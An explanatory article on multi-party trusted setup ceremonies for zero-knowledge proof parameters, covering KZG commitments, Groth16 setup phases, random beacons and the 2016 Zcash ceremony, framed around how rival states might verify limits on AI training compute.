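# Multi-party trusted setup ceremonies and whether rival states could use them for proofs about AI training

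## What are proof parameters, and why does someone have to be trusted to make them?

In a trusted setup ceremony, several people or organisations jointly produce the public numbers that certain cryptographic proof systems depend on. These numbers, called proof parameters, are computed from a secret, and anyone who learned the secret could produce convincing proofs of false statements. Blockchain projects have held dozens of ceremonies since 2016, for uses such as private payments. Governments could in principle use the same proof systems to check each other's work on artificial intelligence (AI).

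Suppose two rival states agree to cap the computation each uses to train an AI model. The cap could be a total number of arithmetic operations or a processing speed, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce such agreements. One state finishes a large training run and claims that it stayed within the limit, and the other wants proof. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) argue that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same. They also want any check to protect models, data and code from theft, so the first state will not simply hand over its files.

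Measurements from outside the data centre can miss a lot of hidden computation. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated how much an electricity record could miss in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*. Using measurements on Nvidia A100 chips, they found that in the worst case the record could not rule out hidden work equal to 1.16 times the declared capacity of the machines. Giving the inspector extra powers, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, lowered the figure to 0.059 at best. But to rerun the work, somebody, or a machine that both sides accept, has to receive the model and the data.

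### Proving without showing

A cryptographic proof would let the first state answer without opening its files. Cryptographers call the party that makes a claim the prover and the party that checks it the verifier, so the two governments here are the proving state and the verifying state. Neither can assume that the other will act honestly. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026), for example, describes a monitoring device for AI data centres that must prevent the prover from hiding significant amounts of information in the monitored traffic and the verifier from extracting the prover's proprietary information.

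Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) describe the same conflict between a trainer and an auditor in *zkLLMPoT*, a system for auditing language models. The trainer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Like a sealed envelope, a commitment fixes its contents and keeps them secret, properties that cryptographers call binding and hiding. The auditor chooses test texts only after the commitment is published, and the trainer then proves how the committed model scores on them. This proof concerns what a finished model does. A proof about a cap on computation would need a different statement, but it would need the same properties that Liang and colleagues require.

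Completeness means that an honest prover can always convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of convincing the verifier of a false one. Zero knowledge means that the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true. A proof is succinct if its size and the time needed to check it grow more slowly than the computation being proved. When Liang and colleagues tested their prototype on a model with 13 billion weights, it took 131 seconds to produce proofs for the operations it covers and less than half a second to check them.

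Many compact proof systems belong to a family called zk-SNARKs, short for "zero-knowledge succinct non-interactive arguments of knowledge". Non-interactive means that the prover sends a single message, which anyone can check later without asking the prover any questions. *PAC to the Future* (2026) puts such a proof at around 128 bytes, shorter than a text message.

### How a long computation shrinks to one hidden number

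The prover first writes the statement as a circuit, a list of arithmetic constraints such as "this number times that number equals this third number". The list for a training run would be enormous. The prover then encodes the computation's values as polynomials, expressions like x² + 3. For any list of numbers, there is a polynomial whose values at 1, 2, 3 and so on are the entries of the list.

The packing lets a verifier check all the constraints at a single point. If every constraint holds, the prover's polynomials satisfy a certain equation at every point. If even one constraint fails, the two sides of the equation are different polynomials, and two different polynomials of degree d (the highest power of x in them) can agree at no more than d points. These systems have about 2²⁵⁴ points, while d might be a few hundred million, so a verifier who checks one random point will almost certainly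 detect a failed constraint. The verifier therefore needs only a way to hold the prover to polynomials that the verifier cannot see, and to learn their values at a point the verifier chooses.

Elliptic curves provide a way to hide a secret number x. An elliptic-curve group is a finite set of points with a rule for combining any two of them into a third. If g is a fixed point in the group, g^x is the result of combining x copies of g. A computer can calculate g^x quickly even when x has 77 digits, but on a well-chosen curve, nobody knows a practical way for today's computers to recover x from g^x.

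Some arithmetic still works on hidden numbers. Combining g^a with g^b gives g^(a+b), so anyone can add hidden numbers, and anyone can multiply a hidden number by a known one. Multiplying two hidden numbers requires a pairing, a function e that takes two points and satisfies e(g^a, g^b) = e(g, g)^(ab). John D. Cook's note *Elliptic curve pairings in cryptography* (2025) gives the same rule in additive notation, with separate groups for the two inputs; using g for both keeps the formulas short. The output of a pairing lies in a different group and can't be fed back in for a second multiplication, so a pairing lets a verifier check only one multiplication between hidden exponents. Every elliptic curve has a pairing, as Cloudflare explains in a post about its cryptography library, but very few curves have one that a computer can evaluate efficiently. Cryptographers call those few pairing-friendly;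 BN254 and BLS12-381 are two widely used examples.

### The KZG commitment

In 2010 Kate, Zaverucha and Goldberg, in *Constant-Size Commitments to Polynomials and Their Applications*, combined these pieces into the scheme now known by their initials, KZG. It starts with a setup. Someone picks a random secret number τ (the Greek letter tau) and publishes

g, g^τ, g^(τ²), g^(τ³), …, g^(τᵈ).

This sequence, called the powers of tau, makes up the proof parameters (also called a structured reference string) that both prover and verifier will use. The number τ is the trapdoor. Many practitioners call it toxic waste because it has no further use once the sequence exists and does harm if anyone keeps it.

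To commit to a polynomial f, the prover computes the single point C = g^(f(τ)). It can do this without knowing τ by raising each published power to the matching coefficient of f and multiplying the results.

Later the verifier names a point z, and the prover answers that f(z) = y. The proof relies on a piece of school algebra: f(z) equals y exactly when x − z divides f(x) − y without remainder. The prover carries out the division, calls the quotient q, and sends the point π = g^(q(τ)). The verifier wants to know whether q(τ) × (τ − z) equals f(τ) − y. That is one multiplication between hidden numbers, and one equation between pairings settles it:

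e(π, g^(τ−z)) = e(C · g^(−y), g).

The commitment and the proof are each a single curve point, which is 48 bytes on BLS12-381, however long the polynomial is. Checking a proof takes essentially two pairings, according to Yannick Seurin's textbook chapter *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*.

### A forgery in small numbers

An example with small numbers and visible exponents shows what the trapdoor can do. If τ = 7 and f(x) = x² + 3, the published powers are g, g^7 and g^49. The prover multiplies g^49 by g^3 to get the commitment g^52, which is correct because f(7) = 52.

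An honest prover claims that f(2) = 7. Subtracting 7 from f leaves x² − 4, and dividing that by x − 2 gives x + 2 with no remainder. At τ = 7 this quotient equals 9, which is also (52 − 7)/(7 − 2). The prover computes the proof g^9 by multiplying the published g^7 by g twice, without learning that τ is 7. The verifier's equation becomes 9 × 5 = 52 − 7. Both sides equal 45, so the proof passes.

A dishonest prover might instead claim that f(2) = 17. Subtracting 17 from f leaves x² − 14, and dividing by x − 2 gives x + 2 with a remainder of −10. To cancel that remainder, a prover who has only the published powers would need g raised to the power 10/(τ − 2), but the parameters provide no way to divide by the hidden number τ − 2. The binding property of KZG rests on the assumption that nobody can do so, which cryptographers call the strong Diffie–Hellman assumption.

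Someone who knows that τ is 7 can forge a proof that f(2) = 17 by calculating (52 − 17)/5 = 7 and sending g^7. The verifier compares 7 × 5 with 52 − 17, finds that both equal 35, and accepts. If f(2) recorded the computation used in the second month of a training run, a state could understate it in the same way, using (52 − 2)/5 = 10 to "prove" that f(2) = 2.

The divisions in these examples come out even, but a forger in a real system would not need them to. Exponents there wrap around at a large prime number, and in that arithmetic, dividing by anything except zero always gives an exact answer. The forger does not need to know f either. In the general method given in *Polynomial Commitment Schemes*, the forger takes any commitment C, chooses any point z and any value y, and raises C · g^(−y) to the power 1/(τ − z). The result passes the check. Nothing in it shows how it was made, because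 only one group element satisfies the verifier's equation for a given commitment, point and value, and the forger has computed that element.

Wang, Cohney and Bonneau point out in *SoK*, a 2025 survey of trusted setups, that knowledge of τ destroys the binding property of KZG and therefore the soundness of every proof system that uses KZG. *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation* (2026) concludes that people who hold the trapdoor for Groth16, a compact proof system from 2016, can forge proofs but cannot break secrecy (zero knowledge) for honest provers. Tampering with the parameters, however, can make an honest prover's proofs leak. A stolen trapdoor is therefore mainly a threat to the verifying state, while malformed parameters are the greater danger to the proving state.

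### Setups with a secret and setups without one

*Updatable and Universal Common Reference Strings with Applications to zk-SNARKs* (Groth, Kohlweiss and colleagues, 2018) gives two reasons for designing a proof system around a secret number, called a trapdoor, that can break it. The first is that cryptographers use the trapdoor to show that proofs leak nothing. They describe an imaginary simulator that holds the trapdoor and produces valid-looking proofs without knowing the prover's private data. If those proofs look just like real ones, the real ones cannot be revealing the data. But a real person with the trapdoor could also produce valid-looking proofs without the data. The second reason is efficiency, because the structure the secret gives the parameters keeps them reasonably short and the prover's work manageable.

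Proof systems that rely on a secret differ in how often they need a new one. Groth16 has a circuit-specific setup, which means its parameters work for only one circuit. A new treaty rule or model design would usually require a new circuit, and therefore a new setup. PlonK, from 2019, has a universal setup. *Performance Bottlenecks in Computing ZK Proofs on a GPU* (2026) notes that PlonK needs only one setup, after which the same parameters work for any circuit up to a maximum size.

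Some parameters are also updatable, meaning anyone can refresh them later. Alin Tomescu's notes *Kate-Zaverucha-Goldberg (KZG) Constant-Sized Polynomial Commitments* describe an update in which someone picks a random number Δ and raises the element that hides τⁱ to the power Δⁱ. This changes the trapdoor from τ to τΔ, so a person who knew the old trapdoor does not know the new one. Groth and colleagues proved that parameters can allow updates if they contain only plain powers of the secret, but not if they embed private polynomials of it.

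A transparent proof system takes its parameters from public randomness, so its setup never gives anyone a secret trapdoor. Wang and colleagues illustrate this with a scheme that needs two unrelated points on a curve. Anyone can run a public constant through a hash function (a standard scrambling procedure) twice, once with a 0 attached and once with a 1, and use the two resulting points. Some number must link the points mathematically, but nobody has ever computed it. zk-STARKs, the best-known transparent proofs, need no trusted party, but they take longer to check and are usually much larger than proofs that do.

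The hashing trick doesn't work for KZG, because each hidden exponent has to be τ times the one before, and hashing yields points with no such pattern. Nor can anyone take a random point, call it g^τ, and compute g^(τ²) from it. *Polynomial Commitment Schemes* reports that nobody knows an efficient way to make the parameters without first choosing τ, although nobody has proved that none exists. So for now, someone has to hold at least part of the secret, at least briefly.

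### Why rivals cannot leave the job to one party

If the proving state generates the parameters, the verifying state learns nothing from its proofs, since the proving state may have kept τ.

If the verifying state made the parameters instead, it would have no reason to fool itself, and the proving state could check their form before using them. Two states could also keep two sets, each using the set it made to check the other. This would be weaker when a third party has to believe the result, because the state with the trapdoor can open any commitment to any value, including a commitment that its rival published. It could show its allies a false proof, one that passes verification, that the rival's training log records a violation. The rival would answer with its own valid proof of the opposite, and outsiders could not tell which state was lying.

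That leaves a neutral party, perhaps an international agency or a respected laboratory, which would choose τ, publish the powers and promise to erase τ. With pairings, anyone can check that each published element continues the sequence correctly, and the neutral party can also prove that it knew τ when it made them. Neither test shows that it has since erased τ. Wang and colleagues explain that digital data can be copied any number of times, so in general no cryptographic proof of deletion is possible. Burning the computer in front of witnesses proves only that one copy is gone. There is a theoretical exception for certain schemes that use quantum computation, but a setup run on ordinary computers can't use it.

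Sealed hardware does not solve this problem. A secure enclave, a protected region of a chip that is supposed to keep its contents secret even from the chip's owner, could in principle generate τ, publish the powers and wipe its memory. But Wang and colleagues note that researchers have found real enclaves insecure. Rival states would also have to trust whoever made the chip. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of methods for verifying chip designs and factories, which found that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary. The adversaries to plan for here are intelligence services, and a neutral agency with one secret on one machine would be an obvious target for them.

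A hidden number behind public values has caused trouble before. Wang and colleagues mention Dual_EC, a random-number generator that depends on two public points. Anyone who knew the number linking those points could undermine the generator.

Developers of proof systems for AI already face the same choice. *ZKTorch* (2025), which proves that a model produced a given output, uses KZG and relies on powers of tau from a ceremony. In *Seal, Then Sample*, Lim and Yong (2026) used a KZG-type commitment to prove sampled parts of a run of the language model Llama-2-70B. For their measurements, they generated the parameters locally with a test routine. They warn that such parameters give no security against whoever made them, and that a real deployment would need parameters from an authenticated ceremony. In such a ceremony, many parties each add a secret, and any one of them can prevent everyone from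 learning the trapdoor by destroying its own secret.

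## How does a ceremony combine many secrets into parameters that nobody controls?

In a ceremony, participants take turns refreshing the powers of tau, each multiplying a new secret into the trapdoor. The trapdoor starts at 1, which everybody knows, so every element of the first sequence is g. The final trapdoor is the product of all the secrets, and anyone computing it from the secrets would need every one of them.

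### One contribution and its checks

A single contribution has six steps.

1. The participant receives the current sequence, P₁, P₂, …, P_d. If everyone so far has followed the rules, Pᵢ equals g^(τⁱ).
2. They check the sequence and the proofs that earlier participants published with it.
3. They choose a secret s at random from about 2²⁵⁴ possible values, leaving out zero.
4. They raise each Pᵢ to the power sⁱ, which gives a new sequence P₁′, P₂′, …, P_d′. Since (g^(τⁱ))^(sⁱ) = g^((τs)ⁱ), this sequence hides τ × s.
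5. They publish the new sequence, the point g^s and a short proof that they know s.
6. They destroy s, together with any random input from which somebody could recompute it.

Outsiders can check from the published record that the new sequence is correct, but they can't check whether the participant chose s at random or destroyed it afterward. They have to trust that at least one participant did both.

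Kohlweiss, Maller and colleagues (2021), in *Snarky Ceremonies*, set out the public checks in full. They use two elliptic-curve groups, as practical pairings require; with a single g, as before, the equations are shorter. The first check is that the powers are consistent with one another:

e(Pᵢ, g) = e(Pᵢ₋₁, P₁) for every i from 2 to d.

If P₁ hides τ and Pᵢ₋₁ hides τⁱ⁻¹, the exponent on the right side of the equation is τⁱ, so the equation holds only if Pᵢ hides τⁱ. Once P₁ is known, applying the equation for each i from 2 upwards determines the rest of the sequence.

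A participant could also sabotage the ceremony by choosing s = 0. That would turn every element into g⁰, the group's neutral element, and wipe out all the earlier secrets. Everyone would then know the trapdoor, which would be 0. The consistency equations would still hold, since 0 = 0 × 0, so the verifier also checks that

P₁′ ≠ g⁰.

The remaining danger is a participant who throws the old sequence away, chooses a number t and publishes g^t, g^(t²), g^(t³) and so on. These powers are perfectly consistent, and the participant knows their trapdoor. To rule this out, the verifier checks that the new sequence builds on the old one:

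e(P₁′, g) = e(P₁, g^s).

The exponent on the left is the new trapdoor, and the exponent on the right is the old trapdoor, τ, times s. Someone who discarded τ and chose an unrelated trapdoor t would have to publish g^(t/τ) in place of g^s. Computing that point without knowing τ is the same kind of problem that a KZG forger faces.

The participant must also prove that they know s as a number, and did not assemble g^s from points that other people had published. Otherwise they might choose a secret that partly cancels someone else's. To make the proof, they put g^s through a hash function whose output is a curve point R. Nobody knows which power of g equals R. They then publish π = R^s, and the verifier checks that

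e(π, g) = e(R, g^s).

The only known way to compute R^s for a fresh R is to know s. Using R^s to prove knowledge of s comes from a 2017 protocol by the cryptographers Sean Bowe, Ariel Gabizon and Ian Miers, on which most later ceremonies rely. They had shown that a prover must know s, but Kohlweiss and colleagues found that a ceremony needs a stronger property, because a dishonest participant sees other people's proofs, and many points related to those people's secrets, before making a proof. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved that, even then, a participant must know s to make a valid proof with a slightly simplified version of the technique.

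A verifier doesn't need to keep every intermediate sequence. For each contribution, it can keep only g^s, the proof of knowledge and the new first power, which together take up a few curve points. The verifier uses the link equations on these records to check how the secrets accumulated in the first power, and the consistency equations on the final sequence to check that all the higher powers match it.

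The consistency equations take most of the time, because there is one for each power. *Trust, But Verify When Using the Powers of Tau* (Baghery, 2025) reports that the designers of the 2017 protocol estimated 55 minutes to check a single update for a circuit with 2²¹ (about two million) multiplication gates. A verifier can check the equations much faster by raising each one to its own random exponent and multiplying them all together, which leaves a single equation to check with pairings. If any of the original equations is false, the combined one almost certainly fails. Without the random exponents, two errors could cancel out.

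### A ceremony modulo 101

In a small example, Alice, Bob and Carol build the first three powers in a group where only an exponent's remainder after division by 101 matters. The table lists the exponents, which a real ceremony would hide by publishing only g raised to each one.

| Participant | Secret | Exponents of the first three powers |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | (1, 1, 1) |
| Alice | 5 | (5, 25, 24) |
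| Bob | 8 | (40, 85, 67) |
| Carol | 3 | (19, 58, 92) |

Alice's third exponent is 5³ = 125, which leaves a remainder of 24 when divided by 101. Bob multiplies Alice's three exponents by 8, 8² = 64 and 8³ = 512, respectively. His first is 5 × 8 = 40, his second is 25 × 64 = 1,600, which leaves 85, and his third is 24 × 512 = 12,288, which leaves 67. Carol multiplies Bob's exponents by 3, 9 and 27 in the same way. The final trapdoor is 5 × 8 × 3 = 120, which leaves 19.

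The checks work on these numbers too. Carol's powers are consistent because 19 × 19 = 361, which leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 101, and 58 × 19 = 1,102, which leaves 92. Her update builds on Bob's because 40 × 3 = 120, which leaves 19.

Suppose Alice and Bob work together. They can multiply their secrets to get 40, so they know the trapdoor is 40 times Carol's secret. Carol picked her secret at random from 1 to 100, and each choice gives a different trapdoor. If she had chosen 48, the trapdoor would be 1; if she had chosen 96, it would be 2. Before she publishes anything, every trapdoor from 1 to 100 is equally likely. Afterwards, Alice and Bob can see g^3 and g^19, but not the 3 or the 19. In a group this small they could try all 100 values, so real ceremonies use groups with about 2²⁵⁴ elements. The honest participant's place in the order doesn't matter for secrecy. If Alice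 were the honest one, Bob and Carol would know their secrets multiply to 24 but would still lack the factor 5.

Carol might try to start afresh by publishing powers with the exponents (3, 9, 27). To pass the link check, she would need the secret that turns 40 into 3, which is 43, since 40 × 43 = 1,720, which leaves 3. But Carol cannot work this out, because she sees only g^40, not the exponent 40 itself.

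### From a closed group to an open queue

The earliest protocol for this task, described in *Secure Sampling of Public Parameters for Succinct Zero Knowledge Proofs* (Ben-Sasson, Chiesa and colleagues, 2015), was much less flexible. General methods for computing with secrets held by several parties already existed, but they were far too slow for this purpose. They required translating the calculation into basic logic operations, which would have made it up to 100,000 times larger.

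Ben-Sasson and colleagues instead had the participants work directly on hidden exponents. Anyone can add hidden numbers by combining points, so the participants are needed only for multiplications. They take turns multiplying in their own factors and proving that they did so correctly. Before the first turn, the participants publish commitments to all their secrets, so nobody can change a secret after seeing the others' contributions.

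This protocol is secure as long as at least one participant is honest, and anyone can check the result from the messages the participants broadcast. For Zerocash, the private payment design behind the cryptocurrency Zcash, it needed 3n + 3 rounds with n participants, and each participant's computer had to run for 14,124 seconds (nearly four hours). The commitments fixed the list of participants at the start, and everyone on it had to stay available until the end. One person could stop the run by dropping out, although the others would know who had done so.

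Zcash's first parameters came from a related protocol, which Bowe, Gabizon and Green (2017) described in *A multi-party protocol for constructing the public parameters of the Pinocchio zk-SNARK*. The Electric Coin Company, which developed Zcash, acknowledged in *Improved zk-SNARK Multi-party Computation Protocol* that this method could not scale beyond a handful of participants. The company wanted a less demanding protocol because Zcash would need new parameters with each upgrade.

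The 2017 protocol by Bowe, Gabizon and Miers removed the commitments, so participants no longer have to register before the ceremony begins. They can arrive at any time, contribute once and leave, and the organisers can accept as many participants as they have time for.

### Why some proof systems need a second phase

Bowe, Gabizon and Miers designed their protocol for Groth16, whose parameters depend on the circuit. They split the work so that most of it would not have to be repeated for every circuit.

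Phase one produces the powers of tau. For Groth16, it also produces two more sequences, one with the powers multiplied by a second secret, α, and one with them multiplied by a third, β, so each participant contributes three secrets. This phase depends only on the circuit's maximum size, so many projects can share the result. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Perpetual Powers of Tau* keeps a phase-one ceremony open indefinitely, and projects can branch off from any point in it.

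Anyone can then convert the phase-one output into parameters for a particular circuit. The circuit determines certain polynomials, and combining the published powers with the right coefficients gives the values of those polynomials at τ, still hidden in the exponent. This step uses no secrets, so anyone can repeat it to check the result.

Phase two adds one more secret, δ. It starts at 1, and each participant chooses a factor δ′, raises g^δ to the power δ′ and raises the circuit-specific elements to the power 1/δ′. This secret keeps the part of the proof that depends on the prover's private data separate from the other terms in the verifier's equation. Participants prove their updates much as in phase one. Wang and colleagues report that phase two runs about four times faster than phase one and transfers a third as much data.

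Both phases need an honest participant, and the equation that a Groth16 verifier checks shows why. A proof consists of three points, A, B and C. The verifier computes a fourth point, X, from the public part of the statement and tests whether

e(A, B) = e(g^α, g^β) · e(X, g) · e(C, g^δ).

If everyone in phase two colludes and learns δ, they can forge a proof of any statement, even if τ, α and β remain secret. They copy g^α and g^β from the parameters and use them as A and B, which makes the left side equal the first term on the right. They then choose C = X^(−1/δ), so the last two terms cancel and the proof passes. If phase two is skipped, δ is still 1 and anyone can do this.

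Collusion in phase one is just as damaging. People who know τ, α and β can calculate a number k for which g^(k/δ) is among the published elements. Raising that element to 1/k gives them g^(1/δ), which they can use instead of δ.

Splitting the ceremony into phases also makes it hard to add people to phase one later. Phase two builds on the finished output of phase one, so a new contribution to phase one makes all the phase-two work useless. Someone who arrives late and distrusts everyone in phase one can't protect themselves by joining phase two.

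The updatable parameters that Groth and colleagues designed in 2018 remove this restriction, because anyone can derive circuit-specific parameters from them without another secret. A sceptic can therefore contribute at any time, destroy their own secret and trust later proofs without trusting any other participant. The update gives no assurance about proofs made under the old parameters.

In the first version of this idea, the number of elements grew with the square of the circuit size, so a circuit with a million gates would have needed on the order of a trillion elements. Later systems such as PlonK needed fewer, although Kohlweiss and colleagues still rated updatable systems as less efficient than Groth16.

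### What the last participant can influence

Dropping the commitments gave the last participant, Carol, an advantage, because she sees Bob's output before she chooses her secret. She can try different secrets, compute the first power for each and keep the one whose result she likes best. Kohlweiss and colleagues give the example of forcing the first bit of the parameters to be 0, which takes about two attempts, while forcing 20 bits takes about a million.

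Bowe, Gabizon and Miers dealt with this by adding a random beacon, a public source of random values that nobody can predict or control. After the last contribution, the organisers apply a value from the beacon as if it were one more participant's secret, which removes any pattern Carol created.

In *Randomness Beacon* (2018), Bowe proposed making the beacon by naming a future block of the Bitcoin blockchain and hashing it about 2⁴⁰ times in a row. Each hash depends on the one before, so extra computers can't speed up the calculation, and a Bitcoin miner who wanted to discard unfavourable blocks would not learn in time which ones to discard. Bowe explained that a hash of the ceremony's own record would not work, because the last participant could predict it. The organisers also had to announce their choice of beacon widely beforehand, since otherwise they could look at several and pick the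 one they preferred.

A beacon can't replace an honest participant, because its value is public. If the value were 7 in the example, the trapdoor would become 19 × 7 = 133, which is 32 modulo 101, and Alice, Bob and Carol could work that out by pooling their secrets. Wang and colleagues write that a secure beacon keeps the protocol secure even if all the participants are malicious, but this can be true only of protection against bias.

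Bowe suspected that the beacon might be unnecessary, although he had not yet had time to write a proof. A short argument shows why bias does not help a forger who attacks KZG. Let τ be the trapdoor before Carol's turn, with at least one honest person's random secret in it, and let s be the factor that Carol picks. To forge, she needs a point of the form

Y = g^(1/(τs − z))

for some number z. But if she had such a point, she could raise it to the power s and get

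Y^s = g^(1/(τ − z/s)).

She would need exactly this to forge a proof under the parameters as they stood before her turn, when she had no influence over them. So however she chooses s, a forgery under the new parameters would also have been a forgery under the old ones. Her choice changes the parameters but brings her no closer to the trapdoor.

The same reasoning does not carry over easily to Groth16, partly because its parameters contain 1/δ as well as δ. Kohlweiss and colleagues proved in 2021 that Groth16 setups are secure without a beacon. Their result also covers ceremonies that used a weak beacon, because the proof tolerates malicious participants and can treat the beacon as one of them. This filled a gap in the security argument for many projects' parameters, since their beacon was a recent blockchain block, which miners can influence.

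### The guarantee and its conditions

*Security Considerations of zk-SNARK Parameter Multi-Party Computation*, by the security consultancy NCC Group, gives the usual version of the one-honest-participant guarantee: if at least one person generates their contribution honestly and deletes the secret, the resulting parameters are honest. The theorem that Kohlweiss and colleagues proved for Groth16 has more conditions.

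*Take an adversary with realistic computing power who may control every participant except one in each phase. The adversary cannot produce a valid proof without knowing private data that make the statement true, provided that the finished parameters pass all the public checks and that each phase includes at least one honest contribution.*

To count as honest in the theorem, a participant must draw every secret at random and never reveal anything about it. They must also check the parameters they receive and refuse to update a sequence that fails the checks. Their contribution must belong to the chain that leads to the final parameters. The honest participants in the two phases can be different people, and nobody needs to know who they are.

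The theorem also rests on several assumptions about the mathematics:

- Nobody can recover a secret number from its hidden powers. Kohlweiss and colleagues use a variant of this assumption that also gives the attacker one hidden fraction, and they show that it is essentially no stronger than the standard one.
- The hash function behaves like a source of fresh random points.
- Attackers produce new curve points only by combining points they have already seen. Cryptographers call this the algebraic group model. Real attackers are under no such restriction, but Kohlweiss and colleagues note that no weaker idealised model has yet yielded a security proof for Groth16.
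- Nobody has tampered with the curve or its starting points.

The security proof shows that a successful forger could be used to solve a problem believed to be hard: finding z, given g^z, g^(z²) and further powers of z hidden in the same way. The cryptographers imagine replacing the last honest contribution in each phase with fresh parameters that contain an instance of this problem. The adversary can't detect the replacement, and if it forges a proof, the forgery reveals z. To fit the replacement into the chain, the cryptographers must know the factors that dishonest participants contributed earlier, which they extract from those participants' proofs of knowledge. Without the proofs of knowledge, this argument for the ceremony's security would fail.

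Kohlweiss and colleagues did not model honest participants running the protocol for several circuits at the same time, so their theorem does not strictly cover ceremonies in which this happens, although many circuits commonly share phase one. Their model does let the adversary build parameters for extra circuits on its own.

Zero knowledge requires much less trust. If the parameters pass the checks, proofs made with them reveal nothing about the prover's data, even if every participant in the ceremony colluded. The colluders' proofs of knowledge show that together they hold the trapdoor. Like the imaginary simulator, they could use it to make equally convincing proofs without the data.

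### The coordinator and the dropouts

In the 2017 protocol, a coordinator publishes the starting sequence, passes it to each participant in turn, checks what each one returns and stores the record. The coordinator also applies the beacon and handles the conversion between the phases. None of these jobs involves a secret, so a dishonest coordinator learns no more about the trapdoor than any other observer.

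The coordinator can still do harm by deciding who takes part. If only the coordinator's friends get a turn, there may be no honest participant. If nobody else runs the link check, the coordinator could also let an accomplice discard all earlier contributions and start afresh. The 2017 protocol leaves the checking to the coordinator and interested volunteers, and in practice many participants skip it. Baghery describes simple attacks that this makes possible, and argues that either every user of the parameters or every participant in the ceremony must verify the final version. His faster method for combining the checks is meant to make this practical. If the combined check fails, a recursive search finds the culprit.

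Participants need to check less than outsiders do. A participant who knows their own contribution was honest needs to confirm only that the final parameters descend from it, by following the links from their own record to the end, and can ignore what happened earlier. An outsider has to check that the chain includes people they find credible, and then take the word of at least one of them that their secret no longer exists.

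Participants who disappear cause little trouble in an open ceremony. If Carol never responds, the coordinator waits until her time runs out and gives Bob's sequence to the next person. Ben-Sasson and colleagues could not skip a participant in this way, because their participants had committed in advance and the result depended on all of them. In general, no protocol can guarantee that everyone will receive a result when most of the parties may be dishonest. Open ceremonies avoid this problem by accepting some bias in the result. Carol could compute her update, dislike the result and walk away, but this gives her no more influence than trying different secrets would.

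### Cheaper and continuous ceremonies

*Powers-of-Tau to the People* (Nikolaenko, Ragsdale and colleagues, 2022) replaces the coordinator with a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain and that no single party controls. The contract checks every contribution, stores the latest sequence and lets anyone who pays the transaction fee contribute. The drawback is the fee, which came to about $315 for a single contribution to a sequence of only 1,024 powers.

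Most of that money went on checking that the powers were consistent. *Lite-PoT* (Ng, Moreno-Sanchez and colleagues, 2025) has the contract check only that a contributor knew the secret linking the new sequence to the old one. The contract accepts the powers as consistent, but anyone who finds an error can submit a short proof of it, and the contract then goes back to the last valid sequence. This raised the practical limit to 2¹⁵, or 32,768, powers, about 16 times as many as earlier contracts could handle. However, somebody has to watch for malformed sequences, since the contract does not look for them.

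Ng and colleagues also found a way to combine many contributions into one transaction. An operator, who does not need to be trustworthy, collects them outside the blockchain and submits the final sequence with a proof that contains three points however many people took part. But combining the proofs could let participants choose values that cancel other people's, so the protocol needs extra safeguards. Even with the savings, 32,768 powers would be far too few for a very large circuit. A circuit that needed polynomials of degree 300 million would require about 9,000 times as many.

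Time also limits a ceremony, because each participant has to wait for the previous one to finish. Wang and colleagues list a 2022 protocol in which the number of rounds grows only with the square root of the number of participants, and another in which people can contribute without waiting for a turn. They consider the second far from ideal because it requires so much communication.

In *Layer 2 Coordinated Trusted Setup for Continuous CRS Generation*, Hassan and Rouhani (2026) propose running the ceremony as a routine service. Small groups, chosen at random from the computers that process a blockchain network's transactions, take turns producing a new set of parameters for the next period. Members first commit to their secrets, as in the 2015 protocol, but the system removes anyone who fails to respond and continues without them. In simulations with dropouts and malicious participants, the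 ceremonies still finished within practical time limits. Frequent replacement limits how long a compromised set of parameters stays in use. But each group needs at least one honest member, because it starts from scratch and the secrets that earlier groups destroyed don't protect its parameters.

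## What do the ceremonies held since 2016 show?

In October 2016, Zcash held what may have been the world's first ceremony, according to Wang and colleagues. It produced the parameters for Sprout, the first version of the currency. The protocol was closed, meaning that all participants committed to their secrets before the first turn. The organisers also took physical precautions that few later ceremonies have matched.

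### Six people in six places

Zooko Wilcox, the chief executive of Zcash, took part and chose the other five participants. In the Electric Coin Company's *The Design of the Ceremony*, he explained that he picked people whose ethics and security habits he trusted. He told all of them that Andrew Miller, a computer scientist who advised Zcash, and Peter Van Valkenburgh, the director of research at the policy group Coin Center, were taking part. The other three used names Wilcox made up, so that an eavesdropper would not know whom to attack.

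Two of the three real names came out within days. "Moses Spears" was Derek Hinch of NCC Group, which Zcash had secretly hired, and "Fabrice Renault" was Peter Todd, a Bitcoin developer who had expressed doubts about the ceremony. The third stayed secret for more than five years, until the whistleblower Edward Snowden revealed in April 2022 that he had been "John Dobbertin", as Locke reported in *Edward Snowden says he's the mystery man* (2022). The United States had charged Snowden with espionage in 2013, and Russia had granted him asylum.

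The choice of participants matters because an outsider has to trust at least one of them. A known critic like Todd is more persuasive than another Zcash employee would have been, and someone who distrusts American intelligence agencies might find Snowden the most persuasive. But Snowden's participation could not reassure the public until 2022, when it became known.

Each participant bought a new computer to hold the secret, removed its Wi-Fi and Bluetooth hardware before switching it on, and never connected it to a network. A second, online computer exchanged messages with the other stations. Participants moved messages between the two machines on write-once DVDs, so an attacker who took over the offline computer could not erase the evidence of how they had got in. Wilcox conceded that a malicious disc might still have exploited a flaw in the DVD reader. If someone later discovers such a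 flaw, investigators can search the stored discs for an attack that used it.

The six stations passed data around for two days. The reporter Morgen Peck watched from Wilcox's hotel room in Boulder, Colorado, and described the weekend in IEEE Spectrum's *The Crazy Security Behind the Birth of Zcash, the Inside Story*. After the ceremony, the memory chips that had held the secret in Boulder were smashed and burned in a fire pit. Todd ran his computer inside a cardboard box lined with tin foil while driving across Canada, then burned the computer with a propane torch. NCC Group kept its machine in a secure facility in Austin and looked for signs of an attack. It also tried to break into a duplicate to learn how easily a participant could steal the secret.

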